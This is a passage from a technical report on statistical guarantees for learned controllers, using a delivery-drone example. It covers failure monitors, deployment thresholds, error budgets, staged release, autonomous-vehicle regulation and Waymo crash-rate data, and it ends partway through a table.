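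In normal traffic, further training reduced the controller's own crash rate from 0.50 per kilometre in the second version to 0.29 in the fifth. But the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, so the crash rate of the controller and monitor together rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes than the second when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more when both drove with it. An assessor who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%.

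These rates come from a crude simulated car that crashed far more often than any real product would. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common. It still undermines the argument, which many developers would like to make, that they can test the monitor once and multiply its miss rate by the failure rate of each new controller. Suppose the drone's controller fails one landing in 100 and its monitor prevents 95% of those failures, which gives p = 0.0005. An update then halves the controller's failures. If the monitor still prevents 95% of them, p falls to 0.00025, but if it now prevents only 75%, p rises to 0.00125 and the drone is too dangerous. The engineers have to test the new controller and the monitor together to find out how many failures the monitor now prevents.

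### Predicting failures during operation

Engineers can also use a monitor to deal with differences between tests and operation as they arise. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict from a drone's depth images whether its controller was about to fly it into an obstacle. The drone needs half a second to stop, so the warning has to come at least ten images before the crash. When the network predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands.

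The guarantee comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, like those for learned controllers, but this one limits the predictor's error rate. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to train the final predictor and calculate the bound. They deliberately chose difficult settings, in which the controller alone crashed 25% or 51% of the time. The bounds on wrong predictions, counting missed crashes and false alarms, were 12.8% and 15.4%, fairly close to the error rates of 10.1% and 12.5% measured in simulation.

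In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures, but a predictor that misses 24% of failures would still catch all 11 about 5% of the time. Farid and colleagues also tested predictors for a robot arm that picks up mugs. In one of three settings, the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 real trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the bound of 13.0%. Thirty trials are too few to show whether the bound was false.

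When failures are rare, a predictor can have a low overall error rate and still be useless. If the delivery drone fails one landing in a thousand, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of safe runs that it interrupts. The quality of the first bound depends mainly on the number of failures in the data, not the total number of runs.

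This limits how much testing a predictor can save. Suppose the drone's controller alone fails one landing in 100, and a predictor has to catch at least nine in ten of those failures to bring p down to 0.001. Showing that it does, at 95% confidence, takes 29 failures, all caught. The engineers need about 2,900 landings to collect 29 failures, almost as many as they would need to test the drone and its predictor as a complete system. A simulator can supply failures faster, but they can replace real ones only if they are of the same kinds and occur in the same proportions.

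The theorem also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments and that the controller does not change. A bound on missed failures is therefore an average over the failures in the training data. If all of those occurred in gusts, the predictor might miss every failure in freezing fog without violating its guarantee. Retraining the controller can have the same effect, since it changes which failures occur. Neither the predictor's guarantee nor the controller's applies in unfamiliar conditions, though the predictor may well still work there.

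### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions behind a safety proof instead of predicting failures directly. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses three learned components to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. Engineers can prove that a model of the vehicle is safe if the real vehicle responds to commands roughly as modeled and its distance measurements stay within a fixed error. Murky water or a strong current can violate these assumptions.

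For each assumption, a monitor estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds. A logical formula combines these estimates into one figure for the whole proof, leaving out assumptions that do not matter at the moment. For example, once the vehicle has detected an obstacle ahead, the assumption that it never overlooks one is irrelevant. Because a vehicle may remain safe when an assumption fails, the combined figure is a lower bound on the probability of safety. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) develops the same idea, with a theorem that bounds the chance of safety when assumptions fail. It recommends dividing the assumptions into parts that separate monitors can check, because a single monitor for all of them is difficult to build.

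On the delivery drone, such monitors could compare the measured drift with the drift the wind model predicts, or the altimeter with the camera. They can reveal a shift nobody foresaw, because they can detect unexpected motion without identifying its cause. They also require no examples of failed landings.

The combined figure is only as reliable as the individual estimates. If a monitor gives 99% confidence in an assumption, the assumption has to hold in 99% of such cases, and engineers can check this only in conditions they have data for. A blurred camera may make the monitor as unreliable as the controller. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that combining the estimates also requires knowing how their errors depend on each other. If two position estimates are each wrong in 1% of landings, both are wrong in one landing in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in one in 100 if the same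 glare always causes both errors.

Ruchkin and colleagues propose experiments in their position paper but report no results, and they leave open how a vehicle should respond when confidence falls. For the drone, the usual response would be to abort the landing and climb away. The engineers therefore also have to show how often an abort succeeds in the unfamiliar conditions that triggered it.

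## How does a bound become a decision to deploy?

An upper bound on p leads to a decision only when somebody compares it with the threshold t, and choosing t means deciding how much harm is acceptable. The drone's threshold has been 0.001 so far, but nothing in the statistics justifies that number. A drone with a bound of 0.0007 passes at that threshold but would fail if t were 0.0005.

### Where the threshold comes from

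One starting point is the performance of whatever the new system replaces. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, list several principles of this kind, such as the rule that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many learned systems, they consider average human performance a promising reference.

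Average human performance can be a low standard. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that the fatality rate for human drivers averages over good and bad drivers alike. A careful driver would be less safe in a self-driving car that only matches this average. The human and automated failure rates also have to cover the same conditions. If human pilots fail one landing in 1,000 but refuse to fly in gusts, their record is not a fair standard for a drone that flies in all weathers.

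Another approach is to decide how much harm a whole fleet may do in its lifetime and derive an acceptable failure rate from that. Civil aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is based on the aim that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the life of an aircraft type. Suppose the drone's operator plans 100,000 landings a year for ten years and accepts a 10% chance that at least one of them will kill someone. The probability of a death per landing must then be at most about 10⁻⁷. If one failed landing in 10,000 is fatal, p can be as high as 0.001. If the pads are in school playgrounds and one failed landing in 1,000 is fatal, t has to be 0.0001, and the number of failure-free test landings required rises from 2,995 to about 30,000.

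Engineers then have to divide the target among the parts of the system. Dong and colleagues do this with fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures cause the whole system to fail. On the drone, a landing might fail because a motor breaks, or because the controller makes a mistake that the safety monitor does not correct. If broken motors account for 0.0002 of the 0.001 target, the controller and monitor together may fail in 0.0008 of landings. If the monitor misses 5% of the controller's mistakes, the controller may make mistakes in up to 1.6% of landings, provided the 5% was measured with this controller.

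A threshold can also come from weighing expected harm against benefit. Suppose a failed landing does $500 of damage on average. At p = 0.001, the expected damage is 50 cents per landing, or $50,000 a year for the fleet. An altimeter that halves the failures for $10,000 a year is worth buying even if the drone already meets t. This resembles the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a developer to keep reducing risk until the cost and effort become unreasonable.

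### What 0.001 means for a fleet

At 100,000 landings a year, p = 0.001 means 100 failed landings a year, or about two a week. If the fleet grows tenfold, the same p means 1,000 a year. A per-landing threshold t does not limit the total harm, so an authority that cares about the total has to limit the number of landings or lower t as the fleet grows.

The failure probability p also does not measure severity. Two controllers may each fail once in 1,000 landings, one by tipping the drone over on the pad and the other by bringing it down in the road. The authority could set a separate threshold for landings that injure someone, but showing that a controller meets a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 landings without an injury, or three years of the fleet's operation. The engineers could instead multiply p by the share of failures that cause injury, but a drone that rarely fails in tests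 gives them few failures from which to estimate that share.

An average over all landings can hide how unequally the risk is divided. Suppose 90,000 landings a year take place in sheltered suburbs, where the drone fails 5 times in 10,000, and 10,000 take place among windy tower blocks, where it fails 50 times in 10,000. The overall p is 0.00095, which meets the threshold, but the tower blocks account for 50 of the 95 failures and only a tenth of the landings. The principle of minimum endogenous mortality partly addresses this. As Dong and colleagues describe it, a new system should not significantly raise the risk of death for the population group with the lowest natural death rate.

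An authority could also require p to be below t in every neighbourhood. With ten neighbourhoods, the operator needs 2,995 clean landings in each, about 30,000 in all. The authority does not need to correct for multiple tests, because it can approve wrongly only if a neighbourhood with p above t passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Requiring more tests can do harm too, if the new controller would replace something worse. Suppose the fleet now uses an older controller that fails 2 landings in 1,000. The new one fails 7 in 10,000 if it is as good as its developers think, and 1 in 100 if it has a serious fault that they missed. Over six months, or 50,000 landings, keeping the old controller causes 65 extra failures if the new one is good, and deploying the new one causes 400 extra failures if it is bad. Deploying immediately therefore leads to fewer expected failures if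 the probability that the new controller is good exceeds 86%, so requiring 95% would cause more failures on average than it prevented. If the drone would only replace trips that people now make on foot to collect parcels, delay does little harm and a stricter requirement is reasonable.

### An error budget for the drone

Now suppose that the engineers complete 6,000 test landings without a failure. The 95% upper bound on p is 0.0005 for the conditions they tested. They estimate that 0.02% of landings in service, or 20 a year, will take place in conditions that never occurred in the tests, and they assume that all of those will fail. An error budget adds up these allowances and compares the sum with t:

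| Item | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Failures in tested conditions | 0.0005 |
| Landings in untested conditions | 0.0002 |
| Total | 0.0007 |
| Left over before reaching t = 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The remaining 0.0003 allows for a change in the weather mix. If no tested condition becomes more than 1.6 times as frequent as it was in the tests, the first item rises to at most 0.0008 and the total to at most 0.001. This margin does not cover the coastal town, where gusts are three times as frequent as inland.

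The engineers also need evidence for the 0.02%. If it is also an upper bound, they have to bound each item at 97.5% confidence to keep 95% confidence in the total, as with the simulator gap. The first item then rises to about 0.0006 and the total to about 0.0008, provided the weather records still support 0.02% at the higher confidence. If the records contain no such conditions, they need to include about 18,400 independent observations to support that figure. The operator may find it easier to reduce the share by grounding the drones in freezing fog and any other weather they have not been tested in.

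An error budget shows where more work would help. Doubling the tests to 12,000 clean landings would reduce the total by 0.00025, while a rule that kept the drones out of untested conditions altogether would reduce it by 0.0002 without any more tests. The budget covers only the errors someone thought to list, and its total is reliable only if the engineers calculated each allowance correctly.

### Doubt about the argument itself

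Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to include the remaining doubt. A risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster X on the condition that the argument behind the calculation, A, is sound. The probability that matters for the decision is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

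For the drone, take 0.0007 as the failure probability if the assumptions hold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they do not, and that the drone would then fail 5% of its landings. The total is

0.99 × 0.0007 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0012

and the drone no longer meets the threshold. It would have been practically impossible for a drone that failed 5% of its test landings to complete 6,000 without a failure, so the flaw has to be something the tests could not show. Perhaps the customers' pads have a reflective coating that confuses the altimeter, and the test pads did not.

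Error rates from other fields give only a rough idea of whether 1% is a reasonable figure. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For simple calculations, Ord and colleagues consider an error rate of one in 1,000 not unreasonable, based on mistakes in hospital drug doses. They also cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in biomedical journals would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions miss many serious errors, however, and a journal article is not closely comparable to a drone's test report.

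The more steps a safety argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of a disaster was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found that the argument had overlooked a bias, which arises because nobody would be left to observe a planet that such a disaster had destroyed. The corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

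One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely close to zero, practically any other value is higher. This reply is weaker for the drone, because 0.0007 is not extremely small and already includes pessimistic allowances, so the true risk may well be lower if some assumptions are wrong. The 5% therefore needs a reason, such as a specific fault that the tests might have missed.

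A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, since both arguments would have to be flawed for it to matter. Ord and colleagues give this answer to another objection, that no argument could ever be good enough because some doubt always remains. More test landings of the same kind reduce only the first term. About 9,820 clean landings instead of 6,000 would bring the total back to 0.001, but if the doubt were 2% instead of 1%, the second term alone would reach the threshold and no number of such landings would be enough.

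### Three readings of the same evidence

The total of 0.0012 combines an upper bound of 0.0005, which the true value probably does not reach, with best estimates of 1% and 5%. With a uniform prior, the expected failure probability in tested conditions after 6,000 clean landings is only 0.00017. Whether the drone meets the authority's limit depends on whether that limit applies to an upper bound or to the expected failure probability.

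| What the authority calculates | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, plus doubt about the argument | 0.0012 | 0.001 | Reject |
| Expected failure probability, including the doubt | 0.00086 | 0.001 | Approve |
| Probability that p is above 0.001 | 1.8% | 5% | Approve |

The last row reflects only how likely the drone is to be too dangerous, not how dangerous it would then be. If a flaw in the argument meant that half of all landings failed instead of 5%, that row would still show 1.8%, but the expected failure probability would be 0.0054. A requirement of "95% confidence that p is below t" has this weakness whichever statistical method supports it. For a fleet whose worst failures could kill people, expected harm is the better guide. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that the quantity of interest is usually the chance of an accident over a stated period of operation,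 and that p is only a means of calculating it.

The calculation also assumes that the operator doesn't respond to failures. If the reflective pads made 5% of landings fail, there would be a 95% chance of at least one failure in the first 59 landings. Over a year of 100,000 landings, the 1% doubt adds 50 expected failures if the drones keep flying, but 0.05 if the operator grounds the fleet after the fifth failure. Monitoring early landings therefore prevents far more failures than reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.5%, at least for flaws that appear quickly and do limited damage each time. Monitoring does not help with a flaw that first appears when the whole fleet meets the same ice storm.

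### How a safety case records assumptions and doubts

The argument assumes that the test pads resemble the customers' pads, and somebody has to notice that assumption. A safety case makes such assumptions visible by setting out the argument as a tree, with a claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The drone's top claim could be that p is below 0.001 in the inland town. The narrower claims would cover tested and untested conditions, and the landing log and weather records would support them.

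Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of this kind for autonomous systems with learned components. Each step of the argument can have a side claim, which states what must be true for the step to work. For the step from "6,000 clean test landings" to "p is below 0.0005", the side claim would be that the test landings were independent and drawn from the operating distribution. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. For example, they might find that a customer's pad can blind the altimeter, which is a reason to think the drone unsafe, or that all the tests took place in summer, which only weakens the evidence that it is safe. The engineers answer each defeater with new evidence, change the claim, or leave the doubt on record for whoever makes the decision.

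Dong and colleagues estimate how often an image classifier errs in operation by dividing its possible inputs into small cells, estimating the error rate in each, and weighting each cell by how often the classifier will encounter inputs from it. They list seven assumptions behind this estimate. One is that the available data represent real operation, which they say may not hold because developers usually collect training data with a balanced number of examples of each kind. A reader who saw only the final estimate and its confidence bound would not know about the assumptions or that this one may not hold.

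### Should confidence in an argument be a number?

Engineers disagree about how to estimate the probability that an argument is sound, which the formula of Ord and colleagues requires. Some techniques aim to calculate it from confidence in the parts of a safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, reviewed twelve of these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found counterexamples to nine and concluded that all such techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

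In many of the counterexamples, a technique gives high confidence despite a serious gap. For example, if a technique averages confidence over 20 hazards, engineers who ignore one hazard and are 95% confident that they have dealt with each of the others still get an average of 90%. With another technique, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%. Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in favour of the techniques, only one experiment with 31 students and one survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would lead to more accurate assessments.

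Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that these failures come from calculating too early. In their method, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and that all objections have been answered, and only then quantify the remaining doubt. They would reject the argument with the ignored hazard before any calculation. They also multiply confidence in the main claims by confidence in the side claim, so the second example's overall confidence is 76.5% when confidence in the hazard list is 85%, and about 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

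They also argue that stating a probability in words can be worse than giving a number, though they accept that numbers can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and this contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

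The reply deals with those counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway had also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, because a technique can give plausible answers in a few examples and still be unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves abandoned an earlier method that added up the doubts at every step. The sum is safe however the doubts depend on each other, but in a large safety case it makes confidence in the top claim very low, however good the argument is.

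For the drone, an assessor can avoid much of this dispute by calculating how much doubt would change the decision. If 5% of landings would fail when the argument is flawed, the total failure probability stays below 0.001 as long as the chance of a flaw is under 0.6%. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the chance of a flaw in its safety argument is one in 10,000, then the chance that a flaw leads to disaster must be below 0.15%. Reviewers who cannot say whether the doubt about the drone is 1% or 3% can still agree that it exceeds 0.6%, and that they therefore need a second line of evidence or a more cautious form of deployment.

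### Releasing the system in stages

The cautious approach is to deploy on a small scale first and expand as evidence accumulates. Many developers already do this, usually by judgement. Bishop and colleagues call it "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast deployment can safely expand.

Their model starts from a belief, held with probability P, that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. The assessor chooses what counts as a mishap and makes no assumption about how often a faulty system would cause one. Suppose the system has met N demands, such as trips or landings, without a mishap, and the operator wants to add k times as many. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have completed the first N without a mishap. Bayes' rule then gives

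P(no mishap in the next kN) = [P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

As usual in conservative Bayesian inference, x takes the value that makes this probability lowest. With P = 90% and k = 5, the worst case is a system that had about a 70% chance of completing the record, and the guaranteed probability is 94%. The number of demands cancels out, leaving only the ratio k. For 95% confidence in no mishap, Bishop and colleagues obtain these ratios:

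| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation, as a multiple of the record |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

An assessor with 92% confidence can allow five times as much operation as the system has completed. The multiple jumps from 5 to 100 in the last row because an assessor who is already 95% sure that there is no dangerous fault needs almost no further evidence from the record to be 95% sure that no mishap will occur.

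Some landings will fail even if the drone meets its threshold, so the mishap here has to be rarer, such as an injury to a bystander. Suppose the assessor is 92% confident that no fault in the controller and monitor can cause such an injury. After 6,000 landings without one, the operator may make 30,000 more, which takes the fleet under four months at its planned rate. If those are also free of injuries, the record is 36,000 landings and the next stage can be 180,000, or nearly two years of operation. The ordinary 95% bound after 6,000 landings would allow for up to 15 injuries in the next 30,000, because it doesn't use the assessor's prior belief.

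A growing fleet uses up its allowance in fewer months. In one example, Bishop and colleagues follow five vehicles through a two-year pilot, with k = 5. The pilot supports 600 further vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts ten months, although it grows again as the larger fleet accumulates experience. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards keeps the allowance from falling below 15.4 months.

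For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace the belief that there is no dangerous fault with a belief that the accident rate is too low to matter during a short trial. They assume 80% confidence that the rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and require 90% confidence that no accident will occur. This gives k = 3, so the fleet can drive up to three times as much as it has already driven without an accident. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 vehicle-months without an accident, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

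The model applies only if the system and its surroundings stay the same, or at least don't become more dangerous. Like any method that relies on a belief in zero failures, it also can no longer be used after an accident. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning, but it becomes a problem later because a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents.

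A more basic objection is that the public bears the early risk. Before the first car has driven, there is no driving record to multiply, and the only guarantee is the prior 80%. The chance of an accident in the first month could therefore be as high as 20%, twice the limit for later stages. If the system has a serious fault, the people who encounter the first few cars are likely to discover it. They have usually not agreed to take part, and most of the benefit goes to the company and its later customers.

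Defenders can reply that someone has to be first, and that a small trial exposes far fewer people than a full launch based on the same evidence. This justifies a staged release over an immediate one, but it does not settle who should live near the first landing pads. The operator could begin with volunteers or over empty fields, but the more it protects the public this way, the less its early landings resemble those in service, where children run towards the drone and wind swirls between buildings. Thirty thousand safe landings in a field would then provide little evidence about the safety of the first hundred in a town.

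## Do regulators and developers rely on such guarantees?

As of late 2026, none of the main international, European, British or American rules for self-driving vehicles requires developers to show, before the first stage of a release, that an upper confidence bound on p does not exceed a fixed threshold. Most require a safety case and let the developer decide how much of it should be statistical. Aviation has a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophic failures, but software developers do not have to show by testing that they meet it.

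### Rules for self-driving vehicles

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global framework for automated driving on June 24, 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes its two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The framework excludes systems that keep learning while they drive, so an assessor evaluates a fixed controller, as the binomial test requires.

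The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case and monitor the vehicles after sale, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single measure of performance. In March, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

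Manufacturers can therefore meet the same standard with different kinds of evidence. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed explanatory text under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the comparison with a competent and careful driver (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Permitted approaches include comparing the vehicle with a model of such a driver and checking the vehicle's behaviour. An assessor could use either approach scenario by scenario without estimating how often each scenario occurs. The result would then be a list of situations the vehicle handles rather than a failure probability.

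The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking, and a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. Manufacturers choose their own criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. They may use other measures if they can show that these also exclude unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

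To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle type meets 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a manufacturer relying on driving alone would need about 30 million hours without a death. The EU limits most of these vehicle types to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would take 2.3 years to reach that total. No manufacturer could realistically do this before approval, so the evidence has to come mostly from simulation, component tests and engineering argument. The performance requirements set no confidence level. The manufacturer's application must have a section on the "uncertainty of the results", where a confidence bound would fit well, but the form does not limit how large the uncertainty may be.

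Some of the European requirements are deterministic. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the braking deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time needed to reach full braking. For a vehicle with belted passengers, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. Closer cut-ins may end in a crash without breaching the requirement. How many crashes that means in service depends on how often other drivers cut in so closely, which the formula does not cover.

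In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the 1,500-vehicle limit for automated valet parking only and left the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged. Parking systems may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests. These tests check whether a system can perform a task, but repeating them a few times gives little evidence of how reliably it does so.

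Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver. The Act doesn't specify a failure probability or a confidence level.

In the United States, manufacturers do not need federal approval before selling a vehicle. They certify that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, none of which yet measures how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles but withdrew it on June 26, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). On July 30 (Holland & Knight, 2026), the agency announced that it was speeding up work on the country's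 first performance standards for such vehicles.

The announcement, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, commits $5 million to a three-year consortium with an industry standards body. It also allows Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year under a two-year exemption, which begins, and may end, before the standards exist. The July regulatory agenda, described in Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), lists a separate notice on performance assessments that will invite comments before the agency proposes any rule. Safety advocates quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* objected that the consortium should not replace binding federal requirements.

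Future American standards will probably look more like driving tests than like a limit on the failure probability p. *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, in Transport Topics, reports that the agency is developing performance tests after robotaxis had trouble in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency crews. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and two laboratories can repeat a test with a parked school bus and expect the same result. A limit on p would be harder to enforce objectively, because the estimate depends on the mix of conditions and takes a very large number of trials.

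### Technical standards on residual risk

Manufacturers can organise their evidence using industry standards such as ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. The developer defines acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and derives validation targets from them, for example a distance to drive without a certain event. The EU regulation uses the same two terms. ISO 21448 includes worked statistical examples, but the developer chooses the values and has to justify them.

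ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for vehicle components that use artificial intelligence, including guidance on the safety requirements for a learned component, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that its remaining errors are acceptable. It does not set a single failure rate for all such components. That would make little sense, because failing to detect a lane marking and failing to detect a child have different consequences.

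UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case and lists the subjects the case must address. It sets no threshold for passing, but it requires developers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. If the drone's safety case assumes that the monitor misses at most 5% of the controller's mistakes, the operator would count the misses in service and revisit the safety case if the share rose above 5%. A developer could use a confidence bound as evidence under any of these standards, but could also comply without calculating one.

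How these standards should apply to software updates is under discussion. A Dutch paper for a UN session in October 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, favours relying on existing management systems and standards such as ISO 21448, which would avoid special test procedures for artificial intelligence and a new approval for every model update. Repeating a full approval each month would be impractical. But in the driving-simulator experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, further training improved the controller while making the combination of controller and monitor slightly worse. A management system would have to require testing the two together to detect that.

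### Aviation's numerical target

American and European aviation authorities both require that catastrophic failures of large aeroplanes be "extremely improbable" and that none result from a single failure. The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from guidance on this rule. Engineers combine the failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors to show that the aircraft meets the target.

Regulators treat software differently. The accepted standard, DO-178C, assigns software to a level according to the worst harm an error could contribute to. At the strictest level, developers have to trace every requirement through to the code, test the code thoroughly and have much of the work independently checked, but they do not have to estimate the probability that an error remains. This approach avoids the billions of hours of failure-free testing that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini,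 calculated would be needed, but it relies on the judgement that careful development makes dangerous errors rare enough rather than on a measured failure rate.

The same approach is harder to apply to a neural network. Engineers can trace the code that runs the network, but they can't trace a decision, such as aborting a landing, to a particular weight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for the safety of artificial intelligence separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan and does not specify what failure bound would be enough for an applicant to show.

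The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to asking for a mathematical guarantee. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. PAC-Bayes bounds are one example. The paper is non-binding guidance for early projects. The bounds achieved so far are far too weak to support a target of 10⁻⁹ on their own, but they could support a component whose mistakes a pilot or a separate system catches, provided the applicant can show how often those mistakes are caught. An estimate such as the one Moss and colleagues made for a runway detector, as part of work towards FAA certification, could have the same limited role.

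### How Waymo describes its release decisions

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi service in the United States, decides whether to deploy in new conditions. The company examines the results of all its safety methods and combines them with engineering judgement about that deployment. It approves the deployment if it finds that the system is ready and creates no unreasonable risk.

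A later paper by Waymo employees, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), proposes criteria for reviewing each new software release. These include predicted collision risk and engineering reviews of matters such as cybersecurity. Neither paper commits the company to a public threshold with a stated confidence level, so outsiders cannot tell how much a good statistical estimate counts when engineers have doubts.

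Using several criteria is reasonable because a predicted collision rate is only an average. Reviewers may have good reason to stop a release that has an excellent average but does not recognise a school bus's stop signal. However, if reviewers can decide which evidence matters most after seeing the results, the error rate of the whole decision is unknown, even if each statistical test has a 5% error rate. A developer could reduce this problem by recording in advance which results would block a release.

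### Fifty million driverless miles

The most detailed independent evidence on Waymo's crash rate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It covers 49.96 million driverless miles and about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. The comparison leaves out motorways, where the driverless cars did not operate.

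The difficult part was deciding which crashes to count, because companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people leave more than half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The 1,692 records from all companies covered 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They classed 159 of these crashes as possibly police-reportable, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars.

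| Crashes | Waymo, number | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
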